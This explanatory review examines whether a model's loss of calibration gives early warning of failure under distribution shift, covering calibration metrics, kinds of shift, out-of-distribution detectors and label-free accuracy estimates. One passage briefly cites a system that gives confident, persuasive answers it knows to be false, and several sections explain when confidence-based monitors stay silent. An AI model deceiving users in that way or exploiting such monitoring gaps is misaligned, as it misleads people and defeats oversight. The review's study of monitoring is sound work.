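# Loss of Calibration as an Early Warning of AI Misbehavior Under Distribution Shift

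## What would it mean for calibration to give an early warning?

A machine learning model that labels images, answers questions or controls a robot can usually estimate the probability that each of its outputs is right. This estimate is the model's *confidence*. A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is separate from skill, because a strong model can still be overconfident and a weak model can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is suitably low.

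Developers test a model on data much like its training data, then release it into a world that changes, and people may not notice the resulting errors until they cause harm. If calibration reliably broke down some time before the errors arrived, an operator could watch for the breakdown and withdraw the model. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but part of the difficulty is conceptual. A model can lose accuracy, confidence and calibration separately, and people who say a model is "becoming unsure" or "losing calibration" may mean quite different things.

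### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave a definition that much later work has taken over. For a network that returns a prediction $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$, where $Y$ is the true answer, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A finite test set cannot check this directly, because confidence varies continuously and the set may contain only one answer with a confidence of exactly 0.8137. Researchers therefore group answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its share of correct answers. A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

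*Expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ answers,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The *confidence gap* is a simpler measure. It is mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers, so it is positive when the model is overconfident. It can be close to zero even when ECE is not. Suppose a model gives 400 answers at 0.95 confidence, of which 85% are right, and 600 at 0.60 confidence, of which 65% are right. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07, but the confidence gap is only +0.01, because underconfidence in the second group cancels most of the overconfidence in the first. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE is statistically biased and depends on the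 choice of bins, so a small rise in ECE between two tests may mean very little.

An image classifier's confidence is the largest probability in its output. A language model's confidence can be measured in several ways. *Token-probability confidence* is computed from the probabilities the model gives to the pieces of text it produces, *stated confidence* is the confidence level it gives when prompted for one, and *sample agreement* is how often its repeated answers to one question match. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated by its token probabilities and badly calibrated by its stated confidence, or the reverse, so a claim about "the model's calibration" is incomplete without the measure used.

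### Why good ranking and good calibration come apart

Operators often care less about the exact confidence values than about whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. This property is called *discrimination*. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on order, adding the same amount to every confidence doesn't change it but can make calibration much worse.

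A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Consider two extreme models that each give 1,000 answers and get 700 right. The constant model has confidence 0.70 on every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help pick out the 300 errors. The sorting model has confidence 0.95 on each right answer and 0.90 on each wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but every answer at 0.90 is wrong and its ECE is 0.305.

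The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes in both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Its decomposition takes little algebra. In a bin with confidence $p_k$ where a share $q_k$ of answers is right, the expected score is $q_k(p_k-1)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2$, which rearranges to $(p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. Averaging over bins with weights $w_k$, and writing $\bar{y}$ for overall accuracy, gives the form derived in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026):

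$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability, the weighted average of $(p_k - q_k)^2$ over the bins, is the calibration term and, despite its name, should be small. Resolution, the weighted average of $(q_k - \bar{y})^2$, measures how much accuracy differs between bins and should be large. Uncertainty, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, depends only on overall accuracy. The constant model has zero reliability error, zero resolution and a Brier score of 0.21. The sorting model has a resolution of 0.21, the highest possible at its accuracy, but its reliability term and Brier score are both 0.245. It therefore scores worse than the constant model even though it separates every error from every right answer.

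The faults also differ in how hard they are to repair. Someone with a few labelled examples could make the sorting model perfect by mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.90 to 0, but no such remapping would help the constant model.

Deployed models can also lose calibration while their discrimination stays stable. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a nine-year study that found this in seven models for predicting acute kidney injury. Tracking AUROC alone would not have revealed that the risk figures doctors might act on had become misleading.

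### Kinds of shift and kinds of misbehavior

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training or test data and the data it now meets. Write $p$ for the original distribution, $q$ for the new one, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its right answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) has compact definitions of the standard types:

- *Covariate shift*: different inputs arrive, but the right answer to any given input stays the same, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$ while $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. Blurred photographs of the same animals are an example.
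- *Label shift*: the mix of right answers changes, but inputs that share an answer look as they did before, so $q(y) \neq p(y)$ while $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$.
- *Concept shift*: the same inputs arrive, but their right answers have changed, so $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ while $q(x) = p(x)$. A new official definition of a disease would do it.

Label shift fits cases where the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. The medical review gives the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. The model may underpredict the risk at a hospital where 20% do, because patients there with the same symptoms are more likely to have sepsis.

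Real shifts are seldom this pure. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that an epidemic changes how many people are ill, while mutations and vaccines change what the illness looks like. For raising alarms, they prefer to distinguish *harmful shifts*, which lower performance by more than a tolerance set beforehand, from *benign* ones, which do not. If the share of positive cases falls from 70% to 30% but the two classes are easy to tell apart, the model still works despite the large change in the data, and an alarm would waste people's time.

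An input unlike the training data is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). In the most extreme cases, none of the answers available to the model is right. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested such a case by giving classifiers of handwritten digits images that showed no digits. Every possible answer was wrong, so they could only examine whether the classifiers' confidence fell.

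*Misbehavior* also covers both *errors*, which are wrong answers or failed tasks, and *harmful conduct*, which is competent action against what developers or users intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction between mistakes and misalignment. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a transmission line, with no information that the line needs maintenance. Its example of misalignment is a system that gives confident, persuasive answers it knows to be false. Confidence is an estimate of being right, so an agent that skilfully carries out a plan nobody wanted can have high confidence that the plan will succeed and be perfectly calibrated about it. Evidence that calibration warns of errors therefore does not show that it warns of harmful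 conduct.

### One thousand answers in four states

In this example, a model gives 1,000 answers at the same confidence, so there is only one bin. State A is the healthy model, and states B, C and D are conditions in which an operator might later find it.

| State | Confidence | Right answers | Confidence gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.70 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
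| C | 0.90 | 700 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| D | 0.98 | 900 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 0.096 |

Now suppose the operator has one alarm on ECE and another on falling mean confidence.

In B the number of errors has tripled, from 100 to 300. Confidence has fallen exactly as far as accuracy, so the model is still calibrated, and only the confidence alarm goes off, not the ECE alarm.

C also has 300 errors, but confidence has not changed. The ECE alarm goes off if someone has the correct answers needed to compute ECE, but the confidence alarm stays silent. Pure concept shift produces this state because a fixed model given the same inputs returns the same confidences, even when the correct answers have changed.

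In D the ECE alarm goes off even though the model gives no more wrong answers than in A. It has only become overconfident. This can happen in practice. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier, its test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which its probabilities got worse, as measured by negative log-likelihood, a score that penalizes confident mistakes.

B shows that miscalibration is not necessary for failure, and D shows that it is not sufficient. Real shifts often fall between B and C. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports tests of 25 models on parallel items in English and other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by 1.8. In such a case, each alarm could detect part of the accuracy loss, but neither would detect all of it.

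The table also doesn't show when changes happen. In C, the calibration error consists entirely of accuracy already lost, so it cannot appear before accuracy falls. ECE could give early warning only if something like D appeared before accuracy fell.

### Three claims that often run together

One claim is that calibration error on a *labelled probe set* rises before accuracy falls. A labelled probe set is a fixed collection of inputs with known right answers that an operator reruns from time to time. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this claim explicitly in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They fine-tuned Pythia language models on mixtures of human text and text generated by the models themselves, and concluded that "calibration degradation precedes accuracy loss, providing an early warning signal". They changed the training data but kept the test questions the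 same, so their result concerns a model that is itself deteriorating. Applying it to a fixed model that meets unfamiliar inputs would need a further argument.

A different claim is that mean confidence drops on shifted inputs before errors mount, so an operator can watch confidence alone, without needing the right answers. Ovadia and colleagues describe the ideal behind this claim, which is that as inputs drift from the training data and accuracy declines, the model's predictions should become correspondingly less certain and calibration should hold. This claim therefore depends on calibration surviving the shift, whereas the probe-set claim depends on calibration failing. Even in the ideal case, confidence falls with accuracy, not before it. The warning is timely only because an operator can read confidence at once, while the right answers may take months to arrive or never arrive.

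The remaining claim is about *agents*, systems in which a language model works through a task in many steps, such as searching, clicking or writing code. The claim is that an agent's confidence drops before it takes the wrong action or fails the task. This concerns a single run rather than a population of answers, so we need to specify what confidence at a given step should predict. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) argues that confidence at step $t$ should approximate $P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$, the probability that the whole task succeeds given the history so far. Whether a single step is "correct" is often not well defined, because many routes can lead to success. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes detecting failure once the run is complete from predicting it while the agent can still change course.

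Support for any one of these claims is weak evidence for the others, because they use different data and signals and differ on when the failure occurs.

### What an early warning has to show

An early warning needs *lead time*, meaning that the alarm must come far enough before the failure to leave time to act. To measure lead time, researchers must mark when the failure begins. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to monitor models that control robots. It sets the failure time at the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone must intervene. An alarm counts as early only if it comes no later than that moment. The choice of moment matters because marking the failure later makes every alarm look earlier.

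AUROC does not measure lead time. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* with language models that fall into endless repetition. One of their baselines flags a response only when it reaches the maximum length. On the model Apertus, this rule scored an AUROC of 0.999, but its median alarm came 3,276 tokens (word fragments) after the repetition began, and it never fired beforehand. They also compare each monitor with randomly placed alarms, because these sometimes precede a failure by luck. On Meta's Llama model, 34% of the random alarms on failing responses came before the failure.

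Lead time is also different from a short delay in detection. The sequential tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm once there is enough evidence that a model's error rate has risen past the tolerance. The alarm is valuable and can come quickly, but it comes after the harm has started.

A signal also needs a *controlled false-alarm rate*, with the threshold fixed before the test. Otherwise, a monitor could get long lead times by sounding the alarm constantly. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore bound the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. False alarms can also outnumber true ones when failures are rare. If 30 runs in 1,000 fail, a monitor that catches all 30 and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy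 runs will produce about 49 false alarms.

Guarantees on false alarms hold only under certain conditions, and distribution shift tends to break them. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for their alarm on models of tabular data, but it requires settings to be fixed in advance. They used known shifted data to choose one setting for their main benchmark, and they acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover this. Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both false alarms and missed or late detections. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run that their method certified. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, though this was still far better than the 0% to 21% for rival methods.

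Finally, the signal has to transfer across models, and preferably across kinds of input. The best monitors that De Negri and colleagues built read a language model's internal activations, not its confidence. On Apertus and Llama, their median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition started. On a third model, Mistral, monitors built the same way still detected 99% of the failures, but their median first alarm came 44 to 108 tokens too late. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* reports a similar problem with confidence thresholds: a threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English does not carry over to other languages. So far, validating an alarm on one model gives an operator reason to test it on another, but not enough reason to trust it there.

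## What happens to calibration when inputs differ from the training data?

Research on classifiers suggests that calibration usually gets worse as inputs move away from the training data. Confidence tends to fall by less than accuracy does, and for shifts in some directions it rises. This is a problem for an operator who watches confidence alone, because that approach depends on the model staying calibrated.

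### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They then distorted the test images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. The original labels still applied to the distorted images, so they could compute both accuracy and ECE for all 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

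The baseline was a plain network, and several other methods were meant to improve on its confidence estimates. *Temperature scaling* rescales a network's outputs after training. *Dropout* repeats the prediction many times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and averages the results. A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of ten networks that started from different random weights. The Bayesian methods learn a probability distribution over weights instead of a single value for each.

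Accuracy fell and calibration worsened with every method as the corruption grew. The table shows ECE for four of the methods, including the median and upper quartile across the corrupted versions. The Criteo columns are for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, where the shift replaced categories in the data with random ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile | Criteo median | Criteo upper quartile |
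|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Ensembles were the most robust on the images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of fifty. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not produce a similar gain, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. On the advertising data, though, dropout had the lowest ECE and the ensemble did slightly worse than the plain network. The Brier score there worsened mostly through its reliability term, which means the decline was due more to lost calibration than to lost resolution.

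Good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict good calibration under shift. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one Bayesian method had the worst accuracy on the ordinary test set but the best Brier score when the digits were heavily rotated or displaced.

These results put most classifiers between states B and C of the earlier example, but they provide little evidence about lead time. Greater corruption intensity doesn't mean a later point in time, and the test sets were corrupted separately, so the results don't show an order of events. Determining whether calibration degrades first requires experiments that follow a model as it changes.

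Results were worse on inputs that belonged to none of the classes used in training. With the digit classifiers, most methods gave high confidence on images of letters. Text classifiers did better on sentences from an unrelated collection, where most methods gave their lowest confidence. But on newsgroup posts about topics left out of training, only ensembles were consistently less confident than on familiar topics. In a test on bacterial DNA with ten known classes and sixty unknown ones, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

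### Why temperature scaling fails under shift

Temperature scaling was the standard repair at the time. Guo and colleagues had found that this one-parameter method was often the most effective way to calibrate a modern network. A classifier computes a raw score, or *logit*, $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ first:

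$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Developers choose $T$ by minimizing the negative log-likelihood on labelled data held out from training. A $T$ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across classes, which lowers confidence. The class with the largest logit still gets the highest probability, so accuracy does not change.

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the logits and equals $1/(1+e^{-g})$. Suppose a group of inputs has a gap of 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88, but the model gets only 73% of them right. Setting $T = 2$ halves the gap and lowers confidence to 0.73, which matches the accuracy. Now suppose the camera lens gets dirty and accuracy on inputs with the same gap drops to 60%. The scaled confidence is still 0.73, because $T$ corrects only for how overconfident the model was on the old data. Guo and colleagues explicitly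 assumed that the training, validation and test data all came from one distribution.

In Ovadia and colleagues' tables, temperature scaling still gave better calibration than the plain network on corrupted images, but it lost the near-perfect calibration it had on clean data. On CIFAR-10, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.022 at the lower quartile of the corrupted versions and 0.180 at the upper quartile. On the advertising data, temperature scaling did worse than leaving the network uncorrected.

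### Shifts from the real world

Artificial blur may poorly represent the ways inputs change after a model is deployed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore tested 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. They tested mammography models on images from other scanners, tissue classifiers on those from hospitals with different staining, and wildlife classifiers on those from new locations. They combined several training methods with ten methods of adjusting confidence after training, and reported four main findings.

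Confidence straight out of training was best calibrated under shift when training combined *label smoothing*, which uses targets slightly below 100%, with *entropy regularization*, which penalizes very concentrated predictions. Among models trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them it halved the ECE of standard training. Neither technique alone was as consistent.

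Including a few images unrelated to the task helped when adjusting calibration after training. The researchers labeled pictures of textures with equal probability for every class and added them to the calibration data, at about a tenth of its size. This improved calibration under shift, even for medical scans. The newer calibration methods designed for shift did not necessarily beat simple ones. One of them lost its significant advantage when ordinary temperature scaling used the same texture images.

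On five of the eight tasks, the adjustments that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on unshifted data. With temperature scaling, this happens because even probabilities score best on the texture images. Fitting to those images raises $T$, which lowers confidence on all inputs, including those that the model handles well.

If a model is underconfident on familiar data, a shift can make it less accurate and still lower its ECE. Suppose developers have lowered a model's confidence so that it is 90% accurate at a confidence of 0.80 on familiar data. With all answers in one bin, its ECE is 0.10. If a shift cuts accuracy to 80% and confidence to 0.78, the number of errors doubles but ECE falls to 0.02. An alarm set to go off when ECE rises would not go off, and the operator might mistake the change for an improvement. Records of ECE therefore have to include whether the model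 was overconfident or underconfident.

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) extends temperature scaling to several domains, but Roschewitz and colleagues object that this needs calibration data from domains that already capture future shifts. They got their best results by starting with large pretrained models, scaling the temperature of each one separately and then averaging them as an ensemble. The texture images often made calibration worse for ensembles. Pretraining helps calibration, but Mohta and Raffel (2021), in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, found that this benefit shrinks when the pretraining data and the task data come from different domains.

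### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, become more certain when an input is far enough from the training data, although we might expect them to become less certain. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

In a *ReLU network*, each hidden unit passes on its input if that is positive and returns zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay switched on, the whole network is just a linear function plus a constant. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region the logits are

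$$f(z) = Vz + a,$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ are fixed for that region.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which traces a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so once the line has left a region it can't come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

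$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l),$$

where $v_k$ and $v_l$ are rows of $V$. The constant stays put while the other term grows in proportion to $\alpha$. If $k$ is the class whose logit grows fastest, its lead over every other class increases without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which is a mild condition for a trained network, and it covers almost every direction.

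For example, if two classes have a logit gap of 0.5, the confidence is 0.62. If the constants are negligible, an input ten times as large has a gap of 5 and a confidence of 0.993, even though it contains no new evidence about its class. Temperature scaling only raises the input size at which this happens. With $T = 2$, the input must be twenty times as large as the original to reach the same confidence.

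The theorem describes inputs scaled up without limit, but images can't be scaled that way because pixel values have fixed bounds. To test how much these bounds limit confidence, Hein and colleagues scaled random noise until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit classifier and 8.1 for the one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, every normally trained classifier still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the noise images. These inputs are extreme, however. The theorem shows that confidence can rise without any rise in accuracy, but it does not predict that this will happen under blur or a change of scanner.

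Tables of measurements have no such natural bounds, and a units error can multiply a value by a thousand. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by factors from 10 to 10,000. As the factor grew, most models' uncertainty became worse at identifying the corrupted records, when it should have become better. It ended up well below chance because the models were more certain about the corrupted records than the real ones. Both single networks and ordinary ensembles failed. One of the few predictive models that avoided this problem, a Bayesian network, was also much worse at predicting deaths.

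Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training on noise. Their method searches for the noise images on which the network is most confident and trains it to assign equal probability to every class for those images. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data, fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. Its average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble those of CIFAR-10 but belong to other classes.

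### Using confidence to detect foreign inputs

Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful as an alarm, because an alarm may need only the ranking of inputs by confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple detector that flags an input if its largest softmax probability falls below a threshold.

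Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as a probability, but it usually gave real digits even higher confidence. The AUROC, here the chance that a familiar input gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one, was 0.90 for telling digits from noise and 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. On familiar data, confidence also tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100.

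The ranking was weakest where the shift was slight. For a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 against tweets and only 0.61 against weblogs, which are closer in style to news.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) built on this baseline with ODIN, a method that widens the difference in softmax scores between familiar and unfamiliar images. On one benchmark, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

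### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that improving scores such as softmax confidence can't solve the problem of detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Softmax confidence reflects how sure a classifier is about which of its known classes an input belongs to, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier can be confident about an input from a different distribution and unsure about one from the training distribution.

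Classifiers can be rightly unsure about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, contain several objects that each have a valid label. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to tell these photographs from ones outside the training distribution, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also trained a small network to separate cars from trucks and showed it an unfamiliar input, dogs, which it labelled as trucks. Its confidence on dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could have separated them. The network had learned features that distinguish trucks from cars, and dogs happened to share some of the truck features.

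Larger models are also overconfident on unfamiliar images. Across 14 ImageNet models and three foreign datasets, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones on average. Used as an alarm, the threshold would falsely flag 5% of familiar images and miss about two thirds of foreign ones. On the dataset closest to ImageNet, the miss rate ranged from 83% for a small network to 56% for the largest model, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

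Li and colleagues also find limits to the usual remedies. Detectors that use a network's internal features are also unreliable, because training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't need. After training on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a network represented dogs almost exactly as it did cats, and a feature-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537. Training the network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of outliers improved detection on most of their benchmarks, but reduced accuracy on shifted versions of the familiar classes by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the outside examples used in training resembled those that came later.

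Li and colleagues' case against ensembles doesn't contradict the 2019 benchmark, because the two results concern different tasks. Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty about which model fits the data. With enough familiar data, that uncertainty disappears, even though the model can still meet inputs unlike the training data. In Li and colleagues' demonstration, detection of such inputs got worse as the training set grew. A blurred dog, however, still has a correct label, so a calibrated classifier should express uncertainty about that label, and ensembles do this better. That advantage doesn't carry over to an animal that belongs to none of the classes.

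How much the objection matters for early warning depends on what the operator wants to catch. If the aim is to catch errors, failing to flag an unfamiliar input does no harm when the model answers it correctly. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, softmax confidence failed to flag about 96% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. The task was the same as in training, so many of those confident answers may have been right. But when an input belongs to an unknown class, every answer available to the model is wrong, so each input that goes unflagged is a confident error.

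Detection also depends on whether the operator screens single inputs or watches averages. Suppose the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and a third of foreign ones. If all the traffic turns foreign, the share of flagged inputs rises from 5% to about 33%, which would be easy to notice. If only one input in a hundred is foreign, the share rises to about 5.3%, and most of the foreign inputs pass unnoticed. Even a complete change can go undetected if confidence is distributed the same way on familiar and foreign inputs, as with the dogs and trucks. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled batches have the same weakness.

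The most direct response so far, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), accepts the conceptual point but attributes some of the poor results to a flaw in testing. In one widely used benchmark, the supposedly out-of-distribution set included a class on which the model had trained. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911. Some reported detection failures are therefore due to flawed tests, though the paper presents its finding as reinforcing Li and colleagues' argument.

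A detector can do well on clean benchmarks and still fail in the hardest case, when images show new classes from the same domain as the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested detectors on eight collections that each cover a single domain. One detector, built on a separate teacher model, missed only 1.09% of images from other domains at a 5% false-alarm rate, but it missed 81.21% of images showing new classes from the same domain. Such images share their style and many of their features with the training data, so a person checking the inputs would also be most likely to overlook them.

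## Can a loss of calibration be noticed when the right answers are unknown?

A loss of calibration can't be noticed directly without the right answers, or *labels*, because calibration is a match between confidence and accuracy, and computing accuracy requires labels. An operator who has labels can measure accuracy itself and doesn't need calibration as a stand-in. Calibration is also harder to measure than accuracy. If 80% of 200 labelled answers are right, the standard error of overall accuracy is just under 3 percentage points. If the operator splits those answers into ten equal bins to compute ECE, a bin with the same accuracy has a standard error of about 9 points.

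Labels often arrive late or not at all. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring after labels arrive from monitoring before predictions reach users, when performance metrics are hard and often impossible to compute. If a hospital model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, nobody can score the prediction until the 14 days are up.

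Confidence is available at once, and Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, set out how it relates to accuracy. Averaging the definition of calibration over all answers gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{P}] = \text{mean confidence}.$$

The middle step works only if the model is calibrated on the new data, not just on the data its developers tested. If it isn't, mean confidence differs from accuracy by the confidence gap, which is what the operator wanted to detect. An alarm based on confidence therefore doesn't go off in the case where calibration has failed most clearly, as in state C of the earlier example.

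### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several methods replace perfect calibration with a weaker assumption. Guillory and colleagues proposed *difference of confidences*, which subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the accuracy on familiar data:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - (\text{confidence}_{\text{old}} - \text{confidence}_{\text{new}}).$$

This allows the model to be overconfident, provided that it is equally overconfident on the old and new data.

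Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed *average thresholded confidence* in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it equals the error rate on labelled familiar data. They then estimate the error rate on new data as the share of answers below the same threshold.

Suppose a model gives ten answers on familiar data with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, and eight are right. The mean confidence is 0.88, and two answers fall below a threshold of 0.80, the same as the number of errors. A new, unlabelled batch has confidences of 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.81.

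| Method | Calculation on the new batch | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.81 | 81% |
| Difference of confidences | 0.80 − (0.88 − 0.81) | 73% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6 of 10 answers above 0.80 | 60% |

An operator who tolerates a drop of five points would do nothing on the first estimate and withdraw the model on either of the others. The operator can't tell from the ten confidences which estimate is closest, because each estimate assumes a different relationship between confidence and accuracy after the shift. The thresholded method assumes that the number of right answers below the threshold still equals the number of wrong answers above it.

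Guillory and colleagues tested ways to estimate the accuracy of 12 ImageNet models on six natural shifts, such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Mean confidence, which usually overestimated accuracy, reduced the error to 9.2 points, and difference of confidences reduced it to 7.2. The best version of difference of confidences, with an error of 5.0 points, also used a regression they fitted to artificially corrupted images with known labels. Standard statistical distances between the old and new data did no better than mean confidence on these shifts, although some had worked well on artificial ones.

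The estimates were much worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Accuracy fell by 87 points on average. The estimates from mean confidence were off by 47.6 points, and those from the best version of difference of confidences were off by 38.9. Fitting the regression to natural shifts instead reduced the 38.9-point error to 29.3, which is still far too large for an alarm.

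### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Garg and colleagues describe another method, by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, that trains two networks on the same data with different random choices, such as the starting weights. It estimates their error rate from how often they disagree on unlabelled inputs.

Garg and colleagues point out that this method also requires calibration on the new data, even though it uses only the predicted classes. Suppose that, for a certain kind of blurry image, 80% of networks trained this way answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two of them disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80% of these images do show cats and the rest show dogs, the expected error rate of one network is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The two figures match because the networks' answers are split in the same proportions as the true answers. If a shift leaves only dogs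 among these images, the error rate rises to 0.80 while disagreement stays at 0.32.

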